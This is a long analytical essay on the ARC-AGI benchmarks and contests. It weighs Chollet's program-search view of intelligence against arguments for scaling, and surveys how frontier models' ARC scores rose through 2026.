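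1. Before the contest, Frieder compressed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model. By Frieder's count it has 176 billion parameters, which at the usual 16 bits each would fill 352 gigabytes. The contest's four graphics cards have 96 gigabytes in total. The model consists largely of "experts", blocks of which only a few process any given word, so Frieder removed some of them and stored the rest at three bits per parameter.
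2. For each task, several agents (copies of the model that can write files and run code) start work in separate workspaces. Each one writes programs that turn the input grids into the output grids and tests them.
3. Another stage, the refiner, inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers.
4. The software records everything the agents do. Frieder used such records to train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, and loaded the resulting weights in one of the final entries.

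In the toy puzzle, an agent might first write a program that crops the shape, turns it and recolours it. The program passes pair 1 and fails pair 2. The agent can see that the program's output is three rows high instead of two, and try mirroring the shape rather than turning it.

Separate workspaces help because the agents can't copy one another's mistakes. If each of three agents had a 60% chance of solving a task and their errors were independent, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. But the agents run on the same model and will often make the same mistake, so the gain is smaller. The refiner also has to recognise the right answer, and the contest allows only two guesses per test input.

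Nguyen and Trinh used the same base model on the same hardware and scored 56.67% on the same leaderboard, about 30 points lower. Their system could also check programs, so the verifier alone doesn't account for the gap. The systems differed in how they compressed the model, how much they trained it beforehand and how they organised attempts. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

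Their experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, are easier to interpret. Its score rose from 26.81 to 44.03. They trained it on 1,036 of its own solutions that had reached the right answer, but most of the gain came from changes to how the model used its time during the contest. They enforced a limit on its reasoning, started a long first attempt at every puzzle before starting any second attempts, and had the model write a Python program after each answer, which they checked on the example pairs. Programs that passed usually gave a correct second guess.

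The time limit allowed about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. This method used nearly all of them on a single chain of reasoning, so any wide search had to happen inside that chain. Greenblatt's method instead generated 2,048 short programs.

A very small network also did surprisingly well in 2026. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million parameters, which started from random weights, reached 35.69% on the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nguyen and Trinh's best run scored 34.86% with an improved version of NVARC's 2025 network, which is about 50 times as large.

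In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains a small transformer from scratch during the test itself, using the public training puzzles and the example pairs of the puzzles it has to solve, with the test answers hidden. The network also learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle that indicates which rule applies. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Methods like this don't use a general language model, so their scores show how well a network can do with ARC data and no knowledge from the internet. Another such method, the 76-million-parameter model, solves about a third of ARC-AGI-2.

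### Winning the games of ARC-AGI-3

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Chen came second. A system would get the winning score if it finished every level with about 17% more actions than the human baseline, but real scores mix efficient levels with failed ones. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Tufa's winning entry in the June milestone round, the Duck, was a 27-billion-parameter open model that treated each game as a coding problem. According to ARC Prize (2026), the software put the state of the game into Python variables, and the model reasoned, ran code on them, took an action and looked at the result. It kept deleting its oldest messages so that it could play indefinitely. Tufa found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the board as an image.

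The runner-up, Reki, used hand-written guidance. Its fallback and exploratory clicks favoured small, button-like shapes in rare colours, and it stopped clicking on kinds of object that never reacted. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and have a separate component choose between them, but its best run did not use this feature. Extra search helped less here than one might expect, perhaps because a game offers no quick way to check whether an action is good.

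Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system scored 75.56% on the leaderboard. Each of its agents tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the model's limited working memory fills up. The model's weights don't change during the games. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first place in the contest's paper track, took a related approach, giving a model the complete record of what it has seen and done and letting it search that record with code.

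An agent that keeps a file of rejected hypotheses is searching explicitly over possible rules, with a language model choosing what to test next. The reusable scripts are a small version of Chollet's library, but each agent builds its own while it plays, whereas Chollet wanted one library shared across all problems.

### How closely the winners follow Chollet's recipe

The systems whose workings are known differ most in what they search over.

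| System | What it proposes | What guides it | What checks the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 (outside the contest) | Python programs | GPT-4o | Running them on the example pairs |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | Output grids | Network with test-time training | Agreement between views |
| NVARC, 2025 | Output grids | Network trained on synthetic puzzles, with test-time training | Agreement between views |
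| Frieder, 2026 | Python programs | Compressed and further-trained language model | Running them on the example pairs, then a refiner |

Every guide in the table is a trained network, which fits Chollet's claim about learned guidance. The two contest winners don't fit his claim about programs. They would fit if a network's weights counted as a program, which is how Chollet and his colleagues treat them when they describe test-time training as refinement. But then almost any learning system would count as program search, and the claim would no longer rule anything out.

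Frieder's system matches Chollet's plan much more closely. A network proposes discrete programs, a computer runs them, and the failures guide the next attempt. In October 2024 Chollet expected a solution built on these ideas within a few years, and two years later a system of this kind scored 87%. But the system lacks other parts of his plan. It writes ordinary Python, so nobody had to design a DSL. It has no network that maps the space of programs or grid states, and no library that grows from task to task. A general language model both guides the search and writes the code, whereas Chollet had pictured a network steering a separate symbolic search.

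In 2024, Chollet also considered models such as GPT-4o too weak to guide the search efficiently. Language models have since become far better at this, mostly through the large-scale training that he thought would not be enough. The contest results alone can't show whether this supports or weakens his argument.

### What the contests can't separate

Each year's winners changed the model, the training data, the search and the engineering at once. No one entered the same system with and without its learned guide, so the contests don't isolate the effect of guidance as the ablations do. The rules also affect which methods win. In 2025 the time limit was too short for long reasoning, so the success of transduction that year is weak evidence about whether program search works in general. The 2026 systems could run long reasoning on the same kind of hardware, and an agent that writes programs did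 very well.

Methods with similar scores can differ in how much pretraining and test-time training they used, and a ranking doesn't separate them. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) points out that training a model from scratch on hundreds of variants of one task is different from adapting a pretrained model to a dozen.

Small differences in score are often noise. Nguyen and Trinh ran identical versions of the NVARC network several times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Teams made about a dozen entries each on average in 2026, and the best of a dozen identical runs would score about three points above the average by luck. ARC Prize limits the effect of luck by showing leaderboard scores on the semi-private tasks and ranking the winners on the private ones. The two scores can differ noticeably. In 2025, NVARC scored 27.64% on the leaderboard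 and 24.03% in the final ranking.

AlexNot probably added about three points to NVARC's result. Together they scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's final score, but NVARC's released network averaged 28.96% on the same leaderboard by itself.

Entrants also tune their systems to the benchmark. To make Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fit, Nguyen and Trinh cut it from 512 experts per layer to 296, partly based on which ones it used on ARC training tasks. The smaller model may have lost abilities that ARC never tests. They also generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles for the NVARC network, but training on them worked no better than training on 1,920 real ones. The synthetic puzzles differed from ARC's in simple ways. For example, the output had the same shape as the input in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. A network that improves with ARC's own puzzles but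 not with other grid puzzles is learning patterns specific to ARC along with any general skill.

The computing limits also apply only to the contest run. They don't cover the large models that wrote NVARC's puzzles or the original training of Qwen, which cost far more than any entrant could spend. A team that switches to a newer open model gets that training for free, and its score rises just as it would if the team had found a better way to search.

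## The case against relying on scaling alone, and the replies to it

In June 2024, Chollet told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would keep improving results but would not lead to general intelligence. Higher benchmark scores alone therefore don't refute him. He thinks that scaling gives a system more skills without making it better at acquiring new ones, that language models owe their skills to programs stored from their training data, and that this is a wasteful way to get them. Researchers who favor scaling dispute each point, though they don't all mean the same thing by "scaling".

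### Skill and the ability to acquire it

When Chollet published *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI's best-known successes were in games. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet concluded that developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance, by writing knowledge into it or adding training data, but that neither method makes it better at tasks they didn't foresee.

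He illustrates this with a large table that stores situations and the right response to each. In a new situation, the system looks up the most similar entry and copies its response. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but its measure of similarity determines how far it can generalise, however much data it holds. Chollet considered the deep networks of 2019 conceptually similar to this table.

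He therefore defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For each task, the measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Each term after skill is a share of the information in the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

- *Priors* are the share that the system already has before it sees the task.
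- *Experience* is the share it picks up while learning, counting only information that is relevant and new to it.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that neither the starting system nor the simplest program fitting the training examples supplies.

The measure then averages over a *scope*, a chosen set of tasks weighted by how much people value them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems both solve a task perfectly, so each has a skill of 1. The first starts with 20% of the solution, learns 30% from the examples and faces a difficulty of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second starts with 80%, learns 10% and faces a difficulty of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. By this measure the first is nine times as intelligent as the second, despite their equal skill. Relevant pretraining lowers a system's score in two ways, by raising the priors and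 by reducing the difficulty. Irrelevant knowledge has almost no effect on the score, so a model trained on the whole internet isn't penalised for its size alone.

Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every task. ARC is a practical substitute. The formula also measures only how efficiently a system uses information. The 2019 paper treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately. A solver that tested 100 million programs per puzzle could therefore score well if it started with little knowledge and needed only a few examples. Knoop and Chollet's later objection that brute force wastes computation depends on a second kind of efficiency, which the original definition leaves out.

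Other researchers have questioned how much Chollet's definition of intelligence covers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all intelligence is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet wrote that he wasn't offering the "one true" definition, only one that researchers could act on. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes "skill is not intelligence" partly a choice of words, though his prediction that skill without intelligence will fail on new tasks is a factual claim.

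### Whether enough skills would do

Patel asked Chollet why it should matter that a model can't go beyond its training if that training covers everything the model will ever have to do. Chollet answered that the world changes every day and the number of possible tasks is infinite, so even millions of training tasks cover almost none of them. He added that if life were predictable enough, evolution would have given people fixed behaviours, as it gave many insects, and nobody would need intelligence.

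Counting possible tasks doesn't settle the matter, though. In 2019 Chollet himself pointed out that the no-free-lunch theorems concern all possible problems, while the problems that arise in our universe are a special subset. Under his kaleidoscope hypothesis, new situations mostly recombine a fairly small number of familiar pieces. The more that real tasks have in common, the more of them a large enough collection of skills will cover. His argument therefore depends on how much novelty ordinary tasks contain, which has to be measured.

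Patel asked Chollet when a boss would notice that a remote programmer was secretly a language model. Chollet said "Probably on the first day", because software development involves novelty all the time. That answer now looks wrong, since coding agents do a large share of the work he described. He had also said that a model able to write software for problems it had never seen would make software engineers unnecessary, but agents now write such software and companies still employ engineers. His prediction that there would be more software engineers in 2029 than in 2024 can't be checked yet.

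Chollet conceded to Patel that memorisation can automate almost anything that doesn't change, and that this might include many jobs. The disagreement is then more about science than about economic value, unless the jobs that involve change turn out to be the valuable ones.

A stronger reply is that large models do acquire new skills from the text in their prompts. Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the weights stay fixed and all the new information is in the prompt. Patel argued that pretraining had made the model a more efficient learner, which would make it more intelligent under Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its vast training data.

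That answer is hard to test, because one can suppose a hidden template behind any success. Chollet thought ARC ruled out such templates. If pretraining taught models to learn, he said, they would do well on ARC puzzles that children can solve. He said he would change his mind if a language model reached 80% on ARC without training that tried to anticipate the test. The field would then "quite possibly" be on track for general intelligence. OpenAI's o3 passed 80% on ARC-AGI-1 six months later, but it used a great deal of test-time compute and had trained on some public ARC tasks, so it was debatable whether it met his condition.

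Patel also objected that people need years of drill before they can do mathematics, and that nobody calls a child's algebra memorised. Chollet agreed that school is mostly memorisation and that people who add two numbers are reapplying a stored program. He thought people differ from language models because they can also do something else when memory fails. By the end both men were describing a spectrum, and Patel said the crux was how much the models already generalise.

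### A database of programs

Knoop and Chollet describe a language model as a database of "skill programs", each of which turns certain inputs into outputs. A prompt works like a query that retrieves one or more of them. With unlimited memory, the model would store a lookup table. Because its parameters are limited, it has to build new programs from pieces of old ones, which lets it generalise a little.

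Chollet attributes scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as parameters, data and computing power increase, to benchmarks that can be solved by memorisation. He argues that if a benchmark resembles a school exam, a model can learn in advance the kinds of solution it needs. A bigger model trained on more data stores more solutions and scores higher. He counts even GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a memorisation benchmark, because a finite number of templates is enough to solve it. He compares a language model to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect any two places when needed.

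Scaling laws, however, describe something more general than exam scores. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in 2020 by a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, measured how well networks predict the next piece of ordinary text, and found that loss fell smoothly as scale increased over many orders of magnitude. Chollet's explanation could still hold for text, because storing more patterns improves prediction too, but the smooth curve is equally consistent with models learning more general methods as they grow. Tests on unfamiliar variants of familiar tasks are better evidence for deciding between the two accounts.

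### The cipher and the sisters

Knoop and Chollet offer two such tests. A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw", and a shift of nine turns it into "ljc". The procedure is the same for any shift, but Chollet said that language models could decode only the shifts that are common on the internet, such as three and five, and failed at nine. He concluded that they had memorised separate cases instead of learning the procedure.

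In the other test, a model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Chollet said that models answered correctly for familiar values of *N* and *M* but failed for unusual ones.

Both observations had support at the time. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple shift cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. A program that carried out the shift would be equally accurate on both. Nezhurina and colleagues, who introduced the Alice problem in 2024, found that the strongest models' accuracy varied widely when only the numbers in the problem changed.

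Reasoning models weakened the evidence within months. When OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, it showed o1 working out a cipher from a single example. Each pair of letters stood for the letter halfway between them, so "oy" (letters 15 and 25) meant T (letter 20). McCoy and colleagues then repeated their tests on o1. It improved most on rare variants of common tasks, where Chollet's account predicts failure. But it still did better, and needed less reasoning, when the correct answer was a probable piece of text.

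*All Code, No Thought* (2025) gives a similarly mixed result. Guo, Sleight and Roger tested up to ten models on 28 ciphers and found that the models could accurately translate even obscure ciphers into English. When asked to solve mathematics problems while writing their reasoning in a cipher, the models managed in rot13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13 that is common online, but struggled in lesser-known ciphers. How well they reasoned in a cipher tracked how often it appeared in training data.

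A model that can run code needs only a few lines of Python to decode any shift, so the failure Chollet described no longer limits what such a system can do. It may still limit what the network can do on its own, as GPT-5's failure on the parity puzzle without code suggests. The Alice question needs one extra step of reasoning, and models that write out their reasoning can take that step.

Results on harder tests support the same conclusion. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached 94% in September 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of original research-style mathematics problems with mostly unpublished answers. He had expected 32% by the end of the year. Unpublished answers can't be retrieved, so a defender of the database view has to say that the models retrieve general methods and combine them. But combining old pieces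 to solve new problems is what Chollet calls intelligence.

### What compression forces a model to learn

Chollet and his critics agree that language models generalise because they have to compress. They disagree about where this leads.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. An ideal code uses one bit for a word that the model gave a probability of ½ and three bits for a word it gave ⅛, so better predictions make the compressed text shorter. The average number of bits per word is the model's loss, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) makes this link between prediction and compression the centre of his account of AI. He writes that other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

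Addition shows why compression might produce general methods. There are a million possible problems that add two numbers from 0 to 999. A network could store all the answers, but the procedure of adding digits and carrying is far shorter. Given enough sums in its training data, a network with limited space does better by learning the procedure. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that this happens with tasks in general. In his account, small networks rely on shortcuts, but with enough data and parameters, real understanding of the task becomes the easiest way to keep improving.

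The pressure to learn a general rule is weak for the cipher. There are only 25 useful shifts of 26 letters each, and a large network could easily store all 650 letter pairs. Text with a shift of nine is also so rare that decoding it would barely improve compression of the training data. A general rule helps compression only as often as it helps predict that data, so Chollet's examples may come from places where the model was under little pressure to learn the rule.

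Patel raised grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much longer training, suddenly gets new ones right. Chollet called it memorisation plus pressure for a shorter solution, and agreed that the result was generalisation. Patel asked why the process should stop there. He argued that if one program for a skill is shorter than a list of cases, then one program for many skills is shorter still, and the end point of this compression would be the general ability to learn. Chollet replied that a model is a big parametric curve, which can generalise only locally.

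Nanda and colleagues looked inside a small network that had grokked addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network was trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers and got the others right. It turned each number into an angle and used trigonometry to add the angles, a method that is exact for every pair. So gradient descent can find an algorithm and encode it in a smooth function. But the network couldn't add numbers outside its 113 inputs, and nobody has shown that a large language model has a comparable algorithm for learning in general.

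Chollet's position on short programs has shifted. In 2019 he wrote that a system which only finds the simplest program fitting its data could not handle tasks that require real generalisation. He gave three labelled points on a line: −0.75 is false, 0.15 is true and −0.1 is true. A learner that sees the first two might choose the short rule "greater than zero", which gets the third wrong. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. But in 2024 he told Patel that the shortest program generalises best, and Ndea now searches for the shortest symbolic model. The older argument, if it is right, is a problem for Branwen, Pachocki and Ndea. The problem is worst when a learner has little data, because two points barely narrow the choice of rule, whereas trillions of words rule out most short but wrong explanations.

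### The Bitter Lesson and the price of scale

The best-known text in favor of scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all tried to build what people know into their programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and systems with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtook their work.

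Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning. His essay therefore doesn't claim that scaling up pretraining is enough, and it supports combining search with a learned guide. It conflicts with another part of Chollet's programme. *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends hard-coding Core Knowledge (innate assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and geometry) into general AI systems. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which is nearly the same list. He wants to build in only the methods that can discover such things.

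Sutton's essay therefore supports learned guidance over hand-written guidance. The ARC contests largely fit this view, since Wind's hand-written operations won in 2020 and trained networks won later. The essay is neutral on whether larger language models are enough, but Sutton himself is sceptical. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to replace them, as another case of the bitter lesson.

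Knoop began the 2024 talk with a version of this history. He said that computing costs fall about a hundredfold every decade. By his figures, a month-long training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $40 billion in 2013 and $400 million in 2023, and should cost about $4 million in 2033. He then asked whether the trend leads to general intelligence or only to more skill.

Falling prices matter because scaling is expensive by its nature. Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors estimated that, when the other factors are well chosen, loss falls with training compute *C* as

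*L* ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵.

Ten times as much compute then cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. If the price of compute fell a hundredfold, the same money would buy a 21% lower loss. Chollet can fairly call that inefficient. His 2017 complaint about rocket launches concerned data rather than compute, but the objection is the same in both cases, that each further step takes more resources than the last.

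Proponents of scaling accept that each equal gain in intelligence costs several times more than the one before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He argued that scaling is still affordable because the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, while the value of each gain rises faster than its cost. This economic argument does not depend on whether Chollet is right that people learn far more efficiently than models.

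Patel added that a small improvement in loss can make a large difference on a task. GPT-4's technical report plotted the chance of solving coding problems on a logarithmic scale. A weaker model may solve a problem once in a thousand tries, a better one once in a hundred, and a still better one once in ten. On an ordinary benchmark, these improvements look like no progress followed by a sudden jump to near-perfect scores.

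The compute needed for a given level of performance also depends on the training method. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of compute. The gain came from dividing the compute differently between model size and training text, with no change in hardware.

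### Different things called scaling

Patel told Chollet that many of his friends who expected general intelligence soon did not think pretraining alone would be enough. They thought developers should also add test-time compute and reward models for chains of reasoning that end in the right answer. They considered this fairly straightforward once a large model existed. Chollet thought this was the hard part and enlarging the model's memory was the easy part. He called it an empirical question.

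His opponents were soon proved right on that point. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning. In October 2024 Knoop called it the biggest genuine improvement in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019. He also said that it had only moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, so the dispute continued over a different kind of scaling.

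In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic and was an author of the 2020 scaling paper, distinguished three kinds of progress. First, scaling up training gives smoothly better results. Second, better algorithms and hardware "shift the curve", so the same money buys a stronger model. He put the gain from algorithms at perhaps fourfold a year. Third, what is being scaled occasionally changes. Until 2023 it was mostly pretraining, and in 2024 developers also began scaling reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

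Noam Brown of OpenAI, who built champion-level poker programs before working on o1, uses "scaling" to mean increasing test-time compute. In a talk in October 2024, he said that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds had improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. A poker bot's thinking is an explicit search, so his example supports both scaling and search.

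Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had been among the strongest believers in larger training runs. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, because pretraining gave companies a reliable recipe. But he said that data is finite and that he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The field was going back to research, he said, "just with big computers". He also said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do. This is close to Chollet's complaint, though Sutskever didn't conclude that the answer is program search.

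| Speaker | What "scaling" covers | What the speaker expects from it |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen, 2020 | Networks, data and compute in training | More and more general abilities |
| Chollet, 2024 | Parameters and training data in pretraining | More skill, but not general intelligence |
| Brown, 2024 | Thinking time on each problem | Gains that would otherwise need far larger models |
| Amodei, 2025 | Pretraining, later joined by reinforcement learning | Smoothly better results |
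| Altman, 2025 | Training compute, data and test-time compute | Predictable gains as spending rises |
| Sutskever, 2025 | Mainly pretraining | Some gains, but no transformation |
| Todd, 2026 | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding | Continued progress through 2028 |

Chollet has widened his use of the word "scaling". In 2026 he remarked that test-time scaling has both depth and breadth, which probably means that a system can spend extra compute on a longer line of reasoning or on more lines in parallel. Similarly, a tree search can look further ahead or consider more moves.

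### What the developers' numbers show

By 2025 there were signs that larger training runs alone were helping less than before. In August, Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the GPT-4o experiment on ARC described earlier, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and a large expansion of reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. Progress was still somewhat faster than before, with the length of software task that models could complete half the time doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

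Later measurements look stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models. In November Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models, the raw networks before reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell 2% a year before the bend and 14% a year after it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining had not hit a limit.

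This refutes the view that pretraining had stopped bringing improvements. It is weaker evidence against Chollet, who expected prediction to keep improving and would say that a bigger database predicts company code better. The measure also misses some of what he would want to test. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

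Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the same article that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was lead author of the 2020 scaling paper with Kaplan, made the same argument that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that progress at the frontier tracks computing power less closely than outsiders assume.

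Taken literally, that supports the claim that larger runs alone don't explain AI's progress, but it doesn't support Chollet's alternative. The algorithms in question improve the training of neural networks by gradient descent, which is still deep learning. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the state of the field, includes a guess that 60% to 80% of progress comes from algorithms and the rest from more compute and data. Neither part involves symbolic search.

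Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a network design saves 10% of the work at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory with little compute would never notice the benefit. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

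### Opinion and forecasts

Not long ago, most AI researchers shared Chollet's doubts about scaling. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a survey of 475 of them by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield general intelligence. The survey measured opinion before most of the gains from reasoning models, and Todd, who scored 18 months of predictions, found that forecasters have since tended to underestimate progress. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous. A respondent who took it to mean larger pretraining runs could answer "unlikely" and agree with Sutskever, Kaplan and Chollet at once. Another may have included reinforcement learning and agents, which would make the same answer a much stronger claim.

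Forecasts have the same ambiguity. In October 2024 Chollet said that general intelligence was "a very long way off", even after models learned to generalise reliably. He now expects it around 2030, earlier than some people who worry far more about rapid progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026, according to Voss. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era". Brockman and Chollet can look at the same models and disagree by years because Chollet is waiting for a system that learns new skills about as efficiently as a person, and a long list of skills won't change his forecast.

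## How frontier models' ARC scores changed, and what drove the change

When Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3, no model reached 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Scores on the two older versions also rose from almost nothing to over 90%. ARC Prize tests the leading models on its semi-private tasks, so it is clear when the scores rose. The reasons are harder to establish, because companies usually change the training, the reasoning and the surrounding software at once.

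### The grid puzzles

From o3 onwards, the scores in this table are for semi-private tasks. The o3 in the table is a preview that OpenAI never released.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per task | 75.7% | | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% | | $4,560 |
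| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | about 10% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's refinement loop | | 54% | about $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | |

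Developers spent the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o mainly on larger pretraining runs, which raised the ARC score by five points. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model at release. GPT-4.5 scored about 10%. Wind's program, which had no trained parts, scored about twice that on the hidden tasks in 2020.

Scores rose sharply with o3, a reasoning model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of compute. o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both levels, so the extra compute went to more attempts, not longer ones. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%. This took 172 times as much compute, so each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points on average. At the higher level, the 100 tasks cost $456,000, or $4,560 each, whereas ARC Prize had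 paid people about $5 per task.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025. When ARC Prize tested the new models that month, they often returned no answer at high reasoning effort. The smaller o4-mini answered only 29 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize advised against quoting its accuracy on those because the remaining tasks were probably harder.

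Chollet predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of compute. Models scored in the low single digits when the benchmark came out in March 2025. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a refinement loop that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro.

Scores kept rising quickly in 2026, and by June Claude Fable 5 had passed the contest's target of 85%. ARC-AGI-1 scores had little room left to improve. Ten entries on ARC Prize's *Results* page have the same score, 98.5%, which suggests that the strongest models all fail the same one or two test inputs.

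### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The next table gives scores on the 55 semi-private games. The standard harness and the provider's harness both carry notes forward, but the provider's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
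| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

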